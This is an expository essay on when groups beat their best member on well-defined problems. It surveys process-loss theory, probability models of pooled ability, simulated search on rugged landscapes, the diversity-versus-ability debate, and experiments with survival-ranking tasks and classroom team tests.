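# Whether groups outperform their best members on hard formal problems

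## What it means for a group to beat its best member

Experimental social psychologists have long compared what people achieve together with what they achieve alone, and management scholars and computer scientists now do so too. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in earlier research, groups often did better than their average member but rarely better than their best one. Whether a group has beaten its best member is easiest to judge on well-defined problems, which have fixed rules and an objective test of how good a solution is. Examples include a sudoku or a timetable that has to respect a list of constraints, but not a company's choice of strategy.

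In a small puzzle of this kind, six students need places in four rooms. Each student values each room at a certain number of points, two rules restrict who may live where, and the aim is the highest total. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each solve it alone. Ana reaches 60 per cent of the best possible total, Ben 80 and Chloe 90. Ben had the best record on earlier puzzles, so anyone choosing one of them in advance would have chosen him. Suppose the three work together instead and reach 85 per cent.

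The group scored 85 per cent, which beats its average member's score of about 77. It also beat Ben, whom a sensible person would have picked beforehand, but it lost to Chloe, who turned out to be best. A headline saying that "the group did better" could be based on either of the first two comparisons.

A group has a weak group advantage when it does better than an average or randomly chosen member, and a strong group advantage when it does better than its best member. Almaatouq and colleagues use the word "synergy" instead of "group advantage". An older name for the strong version is the assembly bonus effect, though some authors define that effect more strictly. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) describes it as performance better than that of any member or any combination of members. Including combinations matters when a task has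 many parts. If Ana knows only the first five answers on a ten-question test and Ben knows only the last five, a group score of eight beats both of them but falls short of the ten they could get by combining their answers.

### Why the comparison needs a nominal group

In the example, the same three people solved the puzzle alone and together. In a real experiment, whichever attempt came second would benefit from the first. Researchers therefore often recruit extra people to work alone and afterwards group them on paper into teams, called nominal groups, whose members never meet. A nominal group has as many members as the interacting group, the people who work together on one solution and can influence one another.

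The comparison is fair because both sides have the same number of people. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) illustrate this with an invented case in *Group Performance and Leadership*. If one person can pull 100 kilograms and four people together pull 105, the group has done better, but nobody would praise it.

Adding people to a puzzle adds chances to solve it. If each person has an even chance of solving a puzzle, one person working alone solves it half the time, while at least one of three people working separately solves it seven times in eight. Three people working together who also succeed seven times in eight do far better than one person, but no better than if they merely adopted the answer of whoever had it, a rule that researchers call "truth wins". Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, treat this kind of gain as an economy of scale and distinguish it from group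 advantage proper.

*Enhancing Team Performance*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that early studies mostly compared groups with single individuals. It took until the mid-1950s for several researchers to judge groups relative to the resources they used. The chapter's rule is that a fair baseline has to count the people, time and any other resources the team used.

### Picking the best member before or after the result

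"The best member" can mean the person with the best past record or the person with the best result on the problem at hand. These two standards differ more than one might expect because results depend partly on luck.

If three equally able people each score 70 or 90 on any given puzzle, independently and with even odds, whoever is picked beforehand will average 80. The best of the three scores on each puzzle will average 87.5, because at least one person scores 90 seven times in eight. A group that averages 85 therefore beats every member's own average but falls short of the best member picked in hindsight. The average best score also rises with the size of the group, even when ability stays the same, and with six such people it is almost 90.

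For well-defined problems, the hindsight standard corresponds to something an organisation can actually do, so I think it goes too far to call the standard simply unfair to groups.

One option is to let three people work separately, score their solutions and keep the best one. This takes three people's labour, whereas picking one person in advance takes only that person's. Someone also has to spend time comparing the solutions, and Almaatouq and colleagues point out that their benchmark leaves out this time.

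Picking the best member in advance also has a weakness, because the pick is only as reliable as the record behind it. If the record consists of a few short puzzles, the top scorer may be an ordinary solver who had a good day, and a group that beats this person may not have beaten its most able member. Studies differ in the standard they use. Almaatouq and colleagues pick the best member by results from an earlier round, while Hu and colleagues use the best performer on the task itself.

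### Provable answers and matters of judgement

The hindsight standard is only practical if someone can tell which answer is best, and this is much easier for some tasks than for others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged tasks on a scale from intellective to judgement. Intellective tasks have an answer that a person can show to be correct, and an algebra problem is the standard example. In judgement tasks, members cannot prove an answer right to one another while they discuss it, either because there is no correct answer, as when a jury chooses the best painting in a show, or because nobody can know it yet, as when a panel forecasts next year's sales.

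The scale measures demonstrability, which is how easily a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. To measure it, Hu and colleagues ask a panel of raters whether an algorithm could solve the task, whether the problem contains enough information for a valid solution, and whether other people would accept a correct answer once someone had explained it. They average the raters' answers to place each task between 0 and 1, so a task can be partly intellective.

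A problem can be well defined without being at the intellective end. In the room puzzle, anyone can add up the points to see which of two assignments scores higher, but it is much harder to show that no better assignment exists. A group may settle on an assignment that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would score higher.

### Quality, time and efficiency

So far "better" has meant a better solution. Almaatouq and colleagues score the quality of a solution as the points obtained divided by the maximum possible. They also measure duration, which is the time until the solver submits an answer, and efficiency, which is the quality score divided by the duration. Which measure matters depends on the job. A relief team may want a decent plan within minutes, while someone with no deadline will care only about quality.

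The three can easily disagree. Say that Ana takes 6 minutes over the room puzzle, Ben 4 and Chloe 10, and that the group takes 5:

| | Quality (%) | Minutes | Efficiency (% per minute) | Person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben alone | 80 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Chloe alone | 90 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| All three separately, best answer kept | 90 | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| The group | 85 | 5 | 17 | 15 |

The group is more efficient than Chloe and less efficient than Ben. Measured in person-time (the time taken multiplied by the number of people working), the group used nearly four times as much labour as Ben for five more percentage points, but less than the three people used in total when they worked separately.

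Efficiency also depends heavily on speed. Halving the time doubles efficiency, but on a puzzle where nearly all answers score between 80 and 100 per cent, going from the worst of these answers to the best raises it by only a quarter. A group can therefore be the most efficient solver with a mediocre solution, so a claim about efficiency should be reported with the quality scores.

### Two ways to call a problem hard

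Whether groups gain from difficulty depends on what "difficult" means. Objective difficulty does not depend on who attempts the problem. For a sliding-tile puzzle, one measure is the number of moves in the shortest solution. For the room puzzle, one can count the parts and the constraints. An easy version has six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. This count of parts and of the dependencies between them is called task complexity. Almaatouq and colleagues also run each puzzle through a commercial optimisation program and record how much work it needs to find the best answer, which puts all versions on a single scale.

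Experienced difficulty is how hard a problem is for the people solving it, usually measured by the share who fail and the time they take. It often rises with objective difficulty, but not always. Almost anyone can add a long column of numbers, even though the task has many parts, and a riddle with very few parts can defeat most people if it depends on one trick. A computer's run time is not a sure guide to experienced difficulty either, since a program may search in a way that no human would.

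If difficulty is measured only by how many individuals fail, groups' advantage can seem to grow with difficulty merely because easy problems leave little room for improvement. If 95 per cent of individuals solve a puzzle, a group can improve on the average individual by at most five percentage points. If 20 per cent solve it, the group can improve by up to 80. A safer design sets difficulty by features of the problem and then checks that people do find the harder versions harder. It also helps to compare problems within one kind of task. Hu and colleagues distinguish a task class, such as room assignment, from its instances, such as the version with 18 students. Two instances of one class can differ in complexity and little else, whereas a riddle and a timetable differ in almost every way.

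### Steiner's account of process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner supplied the best-known account of why groups fall short of what their members could do. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, introduced the approach, and the book *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) developed it. Its core is one equation:

*actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss*

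Potential productivity is what the members would achieve if they used all their knowledge, skill and tools as well as the task allows. Process loss is the performance lost when members have to coordinate or wait for one another, or when they try less hard. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe several causes. A group may pass over the right answer even though a member has proposed it. Members may try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what, because their own effort seems to make little difference, or because they suspect that others are already trying less hard.

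A group's potential performance depends on how the task combines members' contributions. On an additive task, such as shovelling snow, it is the sum of what members can do separately. On a disjunctive task, the group must settle on one member's proposal, so the potential is the best member's performance. On a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member's performance is the limit. Steiner also asked whether members can divide a task into subtasks and whether the goal is quantity or quality. Most puzzles with one answer are roughly disjunctive. If members can split the work, however, the group may do better than its best member would alone, because one person's partial solution may fit together with another's.

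Steiner's equation rules out a strong group advantage on purely disjunctive problems by definition, because the best member sets the group's potential and process loss can only subtract from it. If a group did beat its best member, a defender of the equation would have to say that someone had underestimated the potential.

Later authors found Steiner's model too restrictive. In *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974) complained that researchers had studied the barriers to good group work and neglected the occasions when a group "clicks", as when one member's remark prompts an idea in another and a third sees how to join the two. They suspected that such moments were too rare for ordinary studies to catch. In *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness*, Hackman (1983) objected that Steiner's model makes no provision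 for process gains, and added that psychologists mostly watch groups work in whatever way comes naturally. If that way is a poor one, their studies will record losses that a better way might avoid. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it does not by itself show that process gains exist.

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the amended equation, which they credit to Hackman and Morris (1975):

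*actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains*

The amendment makes a strong group advantage possible but the equation harder to test, because a final score shows only gains minus losses. A group that ends five points below its potential may have lost five points and gained none, or lost fifteen and gained ten. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine how the group worked, for instance by timing how long it took to find its best solution and then how long it took to agree to submit it.

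## What probability and simulated search predict about easy and hard problems

Steiner's equation requires a figure for what a group's members could achieve, and probability theory can provide one. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) calculated how often a group should solve a puzzle if its members only pool their separate abilities. They built their models to re-examine a puzzle experiment Shaw published in 1932. One can use the same formulas to compare easy and hard problems by entering a high or low success rate for individuals.

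### Two models of pooled ability

Model A is the "truth wins" rule in mathematical form: the group solves the puzzle whenever at least one member can solve it alone. Suppose that each person has a chance *p* of solving it and that one person's success is independent of another's. One person then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* members fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case the group succeeds:

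*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

A group of three succeeds with probability 0.999 on an easy puzzle that 90 per cent of individuals solve, and with probability 0.271 on a hard one that 10 per cent solve. Both probabilities are higher than the average member's but, as on Steiner's disjunctive tasks, the group can at most equal its best member.

Model B divides the puzzle into *s* stages. The group needs someone who can do each stage, but this can be a different person each time. In the simplest version the stages are equally hard and independent, so a person who solves the whole puzzle with probability *p* must have a chance of *p*^(1/*s*) at each stage. Applying Model A to every stage and multiplying the results gives:

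*P = [1 − (1 − p^(1/s))^n]^s*

If the hard puzzle has two stages, each person's chance of passing a stage is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.316. At least one of three people passes a given stage with probability 0.680, so the group passes both with probability 0.463. In this model, groups solve puzzles that none of their members could have solved alone, which is a strong group advantage. The table compares the two models with a majority vote, in which at least two of the three members must have the right answer.

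| Chance that one person solves it | Model A | Model B, two stages | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.463 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.0003 |

Pooling the parts raises the success rate predicted by Model A by 19 percentage points on the hard puzzle and by less than a tenth of a point on the easy one. Much of this difference arises because groups in Model A fail the easy puzzle only once in a thousand attempts, which leaves little room for improvement. With three people and two stages, the advantage peaks at about 21 points when roughly 15 per cent of individuals can solve the puzzle. It falls to 4 points when only 1 per cent can, because often nobody in the group can do even one of the stages. Model B therefore predicts the largest strong advantage on hard problems that a few individuals can still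 solve.

If the hard puzzle had ten stages instead of two, Model B predicts that three people would solve it 92 per cent of the time. This is a weakness of the model, because a researcher who chooses the number of stages after seeing the results can explain almost any group success. Lorge and Solomon checked for this. If 5 per cent of individuals and 95 per cent of four-person groups solved a puzzle, the model would need about ten stages, which is more than the number of moves in some of the puzzles they were studying. Such a result would suggest that the members had gained something from one another beyond pooled ability. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, used the Lorge-Solomon model as a baseline for judging whether interaction helps.

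### How the group settles on an answer

Majority voting reverses the effect of difficulty, helping on the easy puzzle and hurting on the hard one. A vote raises the success rate on the easy puzzle from 90 to 97 per cent but cuts it on the hard puzzle from 10 per cent to under 3, because at least two of the three members must already be right. Adding people makes both effects stronger. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that a majority of independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided each juror is right more often than not. The majority becomes almost certain to be wrong if each juror is wrong more often than not.

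The figure for the hard puzzle assumes that two wrong members can outvote a right one. On a puzzle with many possible wrong answers, the two wrong members may well choose different ones. Then no answer has a majority, and the group has to decide in some other way.

The psychologist James Davis worked on a general form for such rules. Davis (1961), in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, tried to predict how groups would do on word puzzles from the results of people working alone. In 1973 he published the theory of social decision schemes. It starts from the ways in which members' answers can be split before they talk, works out how likely each split is, and assigns to each split a probability that the group ends up with the right answer. For three people and a puzzle that each gets right or wrong, this gives:

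*P = p³d₃ + 3p²(1 − p)d₂ + 3p(1 − p)²d₁ + (1 − p)³d₀*

Here *d₂*, for example, is the chance that the group gives the right answer when two members have it. Under truth wins, *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃* are all 1 and *d₀* is 0. Under majority voting, *d₂* and *d₃* are 1 and *d₀* and *d₁* are 0. If the group adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member, *d₃*, *d₂*, *d₁* and *d₀* are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the group does exactly as well as its average member.

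The term *d₁* represents demonstrability, the chance that a lone solver convinces the other two. It hardly matters on the easy puzzle, because only 2.7 per cent of groups have a lone solver. On the hard puzzle, 24 per cent of groups have a lone solver and fewer than 3 per cent have two or more solvers. If the lone solver convinces the others half the time, the group solves the hard puzzle 15 per cent of the time, which is better than its average member but well short of its best. If the lone solver convinces them less than about 30 per cent of the time, the group does worse than its average member, even if it always succeeds when two or more members are right.

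A strong group advantage depends on *d₀*, the chance that the group finds a right answer that no member had. *d₀* must be large enough to outweigh the cases where the group rejects a member's right answer. On the hard puzzle, 73 per cent of groups start with nobody right, so many groups could gain this way. With two-stage pooling, about a quarter of these groups would reach the right answer if the method's assumptions hold.

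### Where the assumptions fail

People with the same training tend to fail on the same puzzles. Suppose individuals solve one hard puzzle in ten because only that one suits a method they all learned. A group of three will then solve 10 per cent of the puzzles, rather than the 27 per cent Model A predicts. Shared mistakes also make voting less reliable. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites Ladha's 1992 proof that Condorcet's theorem weakens when voters' judgements are positively correlated.

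The effect of unequal ability depends on the rule. If three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of solving a puzzle, the group's probability under Model A is 0.955, compared with 0.875 if all three were at 0.5. Under majority voting, the same group's probability is only 0.5, so it would do far better to rely on its best member.

The most doubtful assumption in Model B is that the stages are independent, because someone who can do one part of a logic puzzle can probably do the next. Lorge and Solomon thought equal stages might be unrealistic, and also gave a version that sorts people into four classes: those who can do both stages, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the shares are 10, 5, 5 and 80 per cent, individuals still solve the hard puzzle 10 per cent of the time, but a group of three solves it only 28 per cent of the time, barely more than under Model A. With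 shares of 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent, the group would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Whether pooling helps thus depends on how many people can do only one part, which cannot be inferred from the overall success rate of individuals.

Lorge and Solomon proposed giving the first-stage solution to people who had failed that stage and counting how many could finish from there. They had no such data for Shaw's puzzles, so they chose plausible shares that made the model's predictions close to the observed group results. Model B's fit to those results is therefore weak evidence for it.

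Both models also assume that the group recognises a correct contribution. Lorge and Solomon did not expect an incapable majority to block an able minority in Shaw's groups. The assumption is reasonable for a puzzle whose solution anyone can check, but much less so for a large optimisation problem. *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate, even when the members work separately.

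### Search on landscapes with many peaks

A person either solves one of Shaw's puzzles or fails. On a task such as room assignment, solvers start with a poor solution and improve it step by step, and one member's solution so far can help or mislead the others. Researchers simulate this kind of work with simple programs, called agents, that search for high-scoring solutions and have access to what some of the other agents have found.

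The simulations represent possible solutions as a landscape. Each solution is a place whose height is its score, and neighbouring places differ in a single choice. A solution that no single change would improve is a local peak, where an agent that only moves uphill will get stuck.

The NK model generates such landscapes. A solution consists of *N* yes-or-no choices, and each choice's contribution to the score depends on that choice and *K* others. If *K* is 0, an agent can settle each choice separately and will reach the only peak. If *K* is at its maximum of *N* − 1, changing any one choice alters every contribution, so a solution's score does not help predict its neighbours' scores. Reia, Herrmann and Fontanari (2016), in *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes*, generated 100 landscapes with 16 choices, and thus 65,536 solutions, for each of three values of *K*. They counted one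 peak at *K* = 0, an average of 84 at *K* = 3 and an average of 665 at *K* = 7. Raising *K* adds dependencies between choices without changing the number of choices, so it varies only one of the two aspects of task complexity.

In an influential model that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007, 100 agents search such a landscape together. An agent copies the best solution among its neighbours in the communication network if that solution beats its own. Otherwise it explores by changing one choice at random and keeping the change only if the score rises. Copying spreads good solutions, but once all the agents hold the same solution, they all search from the same spot. If every agent can see every other, they converge very quickly. If the agents stand in a line and see only their neighbours, a good solution spreads slowly, and distant agents keep exploring in the meantime. Lazer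 and Friedman found that well-connected networks did better in the short run and poorly connected ones in the long run.

In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) asked whether this depends on difficulty. They compared a line with a fully connected network on problems with 20 choices, using 100 landscapes for every value of *K* from 0 to 19 and 100 searches on each landscape. They counted a search as a success if at least one agent found the best solution, whereas Lazer and Friedman had averaged all agents' scores. In the long run, the line succeeded more often at intermediate values of *K*, and the difference between the networks faded towards low and high values. They found the same pattern when agents searched for the shortest tour through a set of cities, a problem that became harder as cities were added.

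On a landscape with one peak, every agent can climb to the top by itself, so it makes no difference which other agents it can see. If neighbouring scores are unrelated, another agent's good solution gives no clue to where the best one lies. On landscapes between these extremes, good solutions help agents find better ones but can also draw everyone to the same inferior peak, so the speed of copying matters. Floor and ceiling effects probably also contribute to the curve, since two networks cannot differ much in success rate when both nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

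Reia and colleagues come closer to comparing interacting and nominal groups. In their model, 16 agents, each connected to three others, either change one choice to match their best neighbour or change one at random. The search ends when any agent reaches the highest peak. Agents that never copy form a nominal group. On the smooth landscape, the more the agents copied, the faster they finished. As *K* rose, the best rate of copying fell and the gain over separate search shrank. At the maximum value of *K*, agents finished fastest when they never copied.

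In this model, an agent that does not copy keeps every random change, even one that lowers its score. A person working alone would undo a change for the worse, so the model exaggerates what copying adds on easy problems. The network also mattered more at *K* = 7 than at *K* = 3. Despite the apparent conflict, this may well be compatible with Herrmann and colleagues' result, because 7 is about halfway up a scale that ends at 15.

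In Model B, pooling stage by stage helps a group more on hard problems, whereas in these simulations copying helps less as problems become more rugged. The results differ because the problems are hard for different reasons. Model B assumes that one member's part will fit whatever the others have done, but when *K* is high it usually will not. A long problem with separable parts should therefore favour groups much more than a short one in which everything depends on everything else, even if individuals find the two equally hard.

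How agents copy each other also affects their performance. *Better than best* (Wu, 2024) found that simulated agents who follow a randomly chosen better solution can outperform agents who always follow the best one available, presumably because they stay different from one another for longer. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared two methods in simulations and in experiments with people. In one, solvers worked separately and the best solution was kept. In the other, each solver built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

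### A varied team against a team of the ablest

In the models above, all agents search in the same way. Lu Hong and Scott Page studied agents that search differently. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they reported that a team drawn at random from a varied pool beat a team of the pool's best individual performers. This result, widely known as "diversity trumps ability", compares two teams of the same size rather than a team with its own best member, so it is not evidence of a strong group advantage.

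Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The landscape is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with steps of 12, 4 and 5 looks 12 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps reaches a higher point. In a team of nine, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the team finishes when no member can find a higher point. Over 1,000 landscapes, teams of randomly chosen agents reached an average height of 94.8, and teams of the top performers reached 92.5. The random team did better on 97.6 per cent of the landscapes.

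The top performers lose because they resemble one another. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues list, the nine best agents all used steps of 4 and 12. Together they used only five of the twelve step lengths, while nine random agents would use about eleven. When one of the top performers gets stuck, the other eight are likely to be stuck too.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which assumes that no agent makes a solution worse, that every agent sometimes fails to reach the best solution, that some agent can improve any solution short of the best, and that one agent is better on average than the rest. If one draws enough agents from such a pool, with repeats allowed, a random team will beat a team of the best agents.

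The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the theorem false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal scores, because an agent may then move from one to the other without improving anything. To show that the corrected version is trivial, she imagined six kinds of agent, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that contains all six kinds. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best agent, so the "best" team of fifty consists entirely of these copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so fifty do no better than one. In effect, the theorem compares a team containing every kind of agent with the best agent alone, and its assumptions already guarantee that the team will win.

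Thompson also objected to the simulation. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random team, so she attributed the simulation's result to randomness. Grim and colleagues disagree. They found that teams built to cover as many step lengths as possible clearly beat random teams, which suggests that the benefit comes from coverage and that Hong and Page's measure captured it badly. They also report that Page and Daniel Kuehn had answered parts of Thompson's critique, and that an extra condition about ties repairs the theorem. The repair does not address the charge of triviality, which is harder to answer.

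Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, pressed that charge further. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random team will reach the perfect solution from any starting point, with every member in agreement, and Romaniega takes this as a reason to doubt the assumptions. He adds that such a team always includes the best agent. To show that this matters, he gives an example with four solutions, A to D, and three agents:

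| Starting solution | Score | Agent 1 ends at | Agent 2 ends at | Agent 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Agent 1 is the best, with an average score of 0.75 over the four starting points, while the other two average 0.69. Romaniega states that a team without Agent 1 cannot outperform it, but by his own figures the two weaker agents together average 0.81, more than Agent 1 or either of them alone. Starting from A, Agent 3 moves to B, and Agent 2 takes over and moves to C. This is a strong group advantage of the kind that Model B describes, with each agent doing a step that the other cannot. Unlike people, these agents never reject an improvement and lose nothing by handing over, so the advantage comes easily here.

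Grim and colleagues accept the simulation but doubt that its top performers are experts. On a random landscape, doing well on one problem does not predict doing well on the next, so the best agents are merely the luckiest. When the researchers made the heights of nearby points similar, skill began to carry over between landscapes, and beyond a certain smoothness the team of top performers won narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1). Giving the agents a wider range of step lengths put the random team ahead again, while smaller teams favoured the top performers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which members' individual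 ability tended to matter more than their diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems.

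## Experiments and classroom tests on judgement and knowledge questions

A group can use a member's right answer only if the others accept it. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of the psychologists who compared groups with their best members used tasks that make this difficult, such as ranking equipment for an emergency. Later work on formal problems started from their results, including *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* (Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues, 2002), which drew on them for its hypotheses about groups that solve sliding-tile puzzles.

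### Ranking equipment for survival on the Moon

In the NASA Moon exercise, people imagine that they have crash-landed on the Moon and must reach their mother ship. They rank 15 items, from oxygen tanks to a box of matches, by how useful each would be. The score is the sum of the differences between their ranks and those of NASA's experts, so lower is better. A perfect ranking scores 0, a random one averages about 75, and the reverse of the experts' ranking scores 112.

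The task has an answer key, but group members cannot prove during discussion that an answer is correct. The key is expert opinion, so Steinbock and colleagues preferred a puzzle whose solutions they could score by counting moves.

In *Individual Versus Group Problem Solving* (1982), Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger used the exercise to test a "best-member strategy", in which a group finds its ablest member and adopts that person's ranking. According to Steinbock and colleagues' summary, groups showed a weak advantage by producing better rankings than their average member, but not a strong one, since they only matched their best member.

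Bottger's doctoral thesis, *Group composition and performance*, examined what explains such results in four studies of the same exercise, with 400 people and 70 interacting groups. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of group size, so going from two members to four helped about as much as going from four to eight. Larger size helped more when members were able and when the group gave more weight to its experts. To weight expertise well, groups had to let members speak in proportion to it. Members judged one another's influence mainly by how much each person talked, but actual influence depended mainly on expertise.

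A group can also beat its best member on a ranking task without any discussion. Suppose that the right order of four items is 1, 2, 3, 4, and that each of three members has swapped a different pair of neighbours. Each has an error score of 2. Adding up the three ranks for each item and sorting the items by their totals gives the right order, because the other two members order each swapped pair correctly. A group that discusses the Moon exercise and beats its best member may therefore have done no more than average its members' rankings.

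Even so, few groups beat their best member. *The Joint Effects of Group Composition and Instruction in Consensus-Seeking* (Waugh, 1996) describes a 1992 study by Kandell that formed groups from people with different preferences on the Myers-Briggs personality test. These mixed groups did better than uniform ones on a complex decision problem, but only three of the thirteen beat their best member. One reason may be that members share some mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

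David and Frank Johnson's textbook *Joining Together* (1975) is more optimistic. According to Steinbock and colleagues, it reports that groups equal or beat their best member when members decide alone before the discussion. This makes sense, since people who have already written down an answer are less likely to drift towards the first speaker's proposal, and the group has more distinct answers to compare. But researchers comparing a group with its own best member normally have to collect individual answers first, so many of the groups that fell short had also decided alone first. A proper test would have some groups start with private answers and others start talking at once, and compare both with nominal groups.

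### Changing how groups decide

Many of these studies are open to Hackman's objection, because they left groups to decide in their own way. Waugh instead gave some of 38 student groups instructions for reaching consensus on the Moon exercise. A questionnaire then measured how often groups had voted, averaged their ranks or traded concessions. The instructed groups scored better, and more of them beat their best member. Mixing personality types made no significant difference this time, which weakens the case for Kandell's explanation.

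In two experiments, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*) told groups either to collaborate or to identify their best member and build on that person's answer. They gave each rule either as a plain instruction or through an analogy. Groups were most likely to beat their best member when an analogy led them to start from that member's answer. Starting from the best member's answer differs from the advice to seek consensus, but both methods discourage groups from simply compromising between members' answers.

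Training individuals may improve group performance as much as changing the discussion does. Bottger and Yetton, in *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, studied 169 managers and 207 business students in 80 groups. Training in the use of task knowledge improved both members' resources and group performance by 0.6 standard deviations. The groups apparently improved because their members did, so the comparison between a group and its best member would stay much the same.

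### The state of the evidence in 1982

In the same year as Yetton and Bottger's study, Gayle Hill published *Group Versus Individual Performance*, a review of several decades of experiments. It separates four benchmarks that earlier writers had often conflated: a single individual, the most competent person in a set of people working alone, the pooled answers of such a set, and mathematical models such as Lorge and Solomon's. Hill concentrated on studies that assigned participants at random, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for effects of group work.

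Groups generally did better than the average individual but often worse than the best person in a nominal group, and often worse than pooling models predicted they could. Hill took this as support for Steiner's account of process loss but also found some evidence of process gains. Waugh reports that Hill's review suggests a group can beat its best member on difficult, abstract problems only if members have pieces of knowledge or skill that do not overlap and the group combines those pieces in its solution.

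The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, partly because members often fail to share what only they know.

### Computer support and the best member

In the 1980s, companies and universities built group decision support systems, software that let members enter proposals, often anonymously, and encouraged everyone to take part equally. These features should help a capable but shy member. They also remove the cues a group might use to recognise its expert, and give weak members a larger share of the discussion.

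Gallupe (1990), in *Suppressing the contribution of the group's best member*, ran two experiments with two different software systems and the same type of task. In both, the software suppressed the best member's contribution. Steinbock and colleagues describe the task as a judgement problem with several parts and report that the groups did significantly worse than their best individuals. Yetton and Bottger's groups, which had no such software, had performed as well as their best members. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also had different participants.

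*Group decision support* tests one feature more directly. Twenty-four groups of five professionals and managers discussed a complex ranking problem by computer conference. Some groups elected a discussion leader, some received regular tables showing each item's average rank and the level of agreement, some had both, and some had neither. The tables made groups less likely to reach a decision better than every member's initial one. The averages probably pulled members towards the middle, even when one had good reasons for an unusual ranking. The size of the effect is uncertain because each of the four conditions had only about six groups.

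### Student teams that outscore their best member

The strongest claim that groups outperform their best members came from university classrooms. Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black (1989) argued that laboratory groups do badly because they consist of strangers who work on artificial problems for little reward. They studied 222 student teams of three to eight members that worked together throughout a course. Each student took a test of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone, then took it again with the team. Both scores counted towards the course grade. In 215 of the 222 teams (97 per cent), the team's total was higher than its best member's.

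Watson and colleagues followed class groups that spent more than 30 hours together and again found results overwhelmingly in favour of groups. *Getting Started with Team Learning*, a guide for teachers, attributes the classroom result to trust, because members who know one another worry less about being wrong and argue more freely.

R. Scott Tindale and James Larson replied in 1992 that a total score can hide what happens on each question. In this invented example, three students and their team answer five questions:

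| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Team | Did any member know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | yes |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | yes |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **4** | **5** |

The team got four answers right on the whole test, one more than Ana, its best member. But it never found an answer that all its members had missed, and it rejected Chloe's right answer on question 5. Under the truth-wins rule it would have scored five, so it still shows a process loss.

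Majority voting alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose three equally able students each have a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The best of the three will score about 74 on average, because one of them is usually a little lucky. A majority vote will score about 78. Under the "truth wins" rule, where the team is right whenever any member is, it would score about 97. A team therefore has a good chance of outscoring its best member even without discussion, and the chance is higher for larger teams.

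Tindale and colleagues describe the dispute over the 1989 results. Tindale and Larson ran computer simulations based on those results and added their own data from similar conditions. They concluded that the teams had very probably not shown an assembly bonus effect, and that they had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups. Michaelsen, Watson, Black and Albert Schwartzkopf replied that the simulation was incorrect, that the new data were too limited to support the conclusion, and that Tindale and Larson had exaggerated how well laboratory groups do. Tindale and Larson stood by their position. In 1995, Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw also found a bonus in total scores but none on individual questions.

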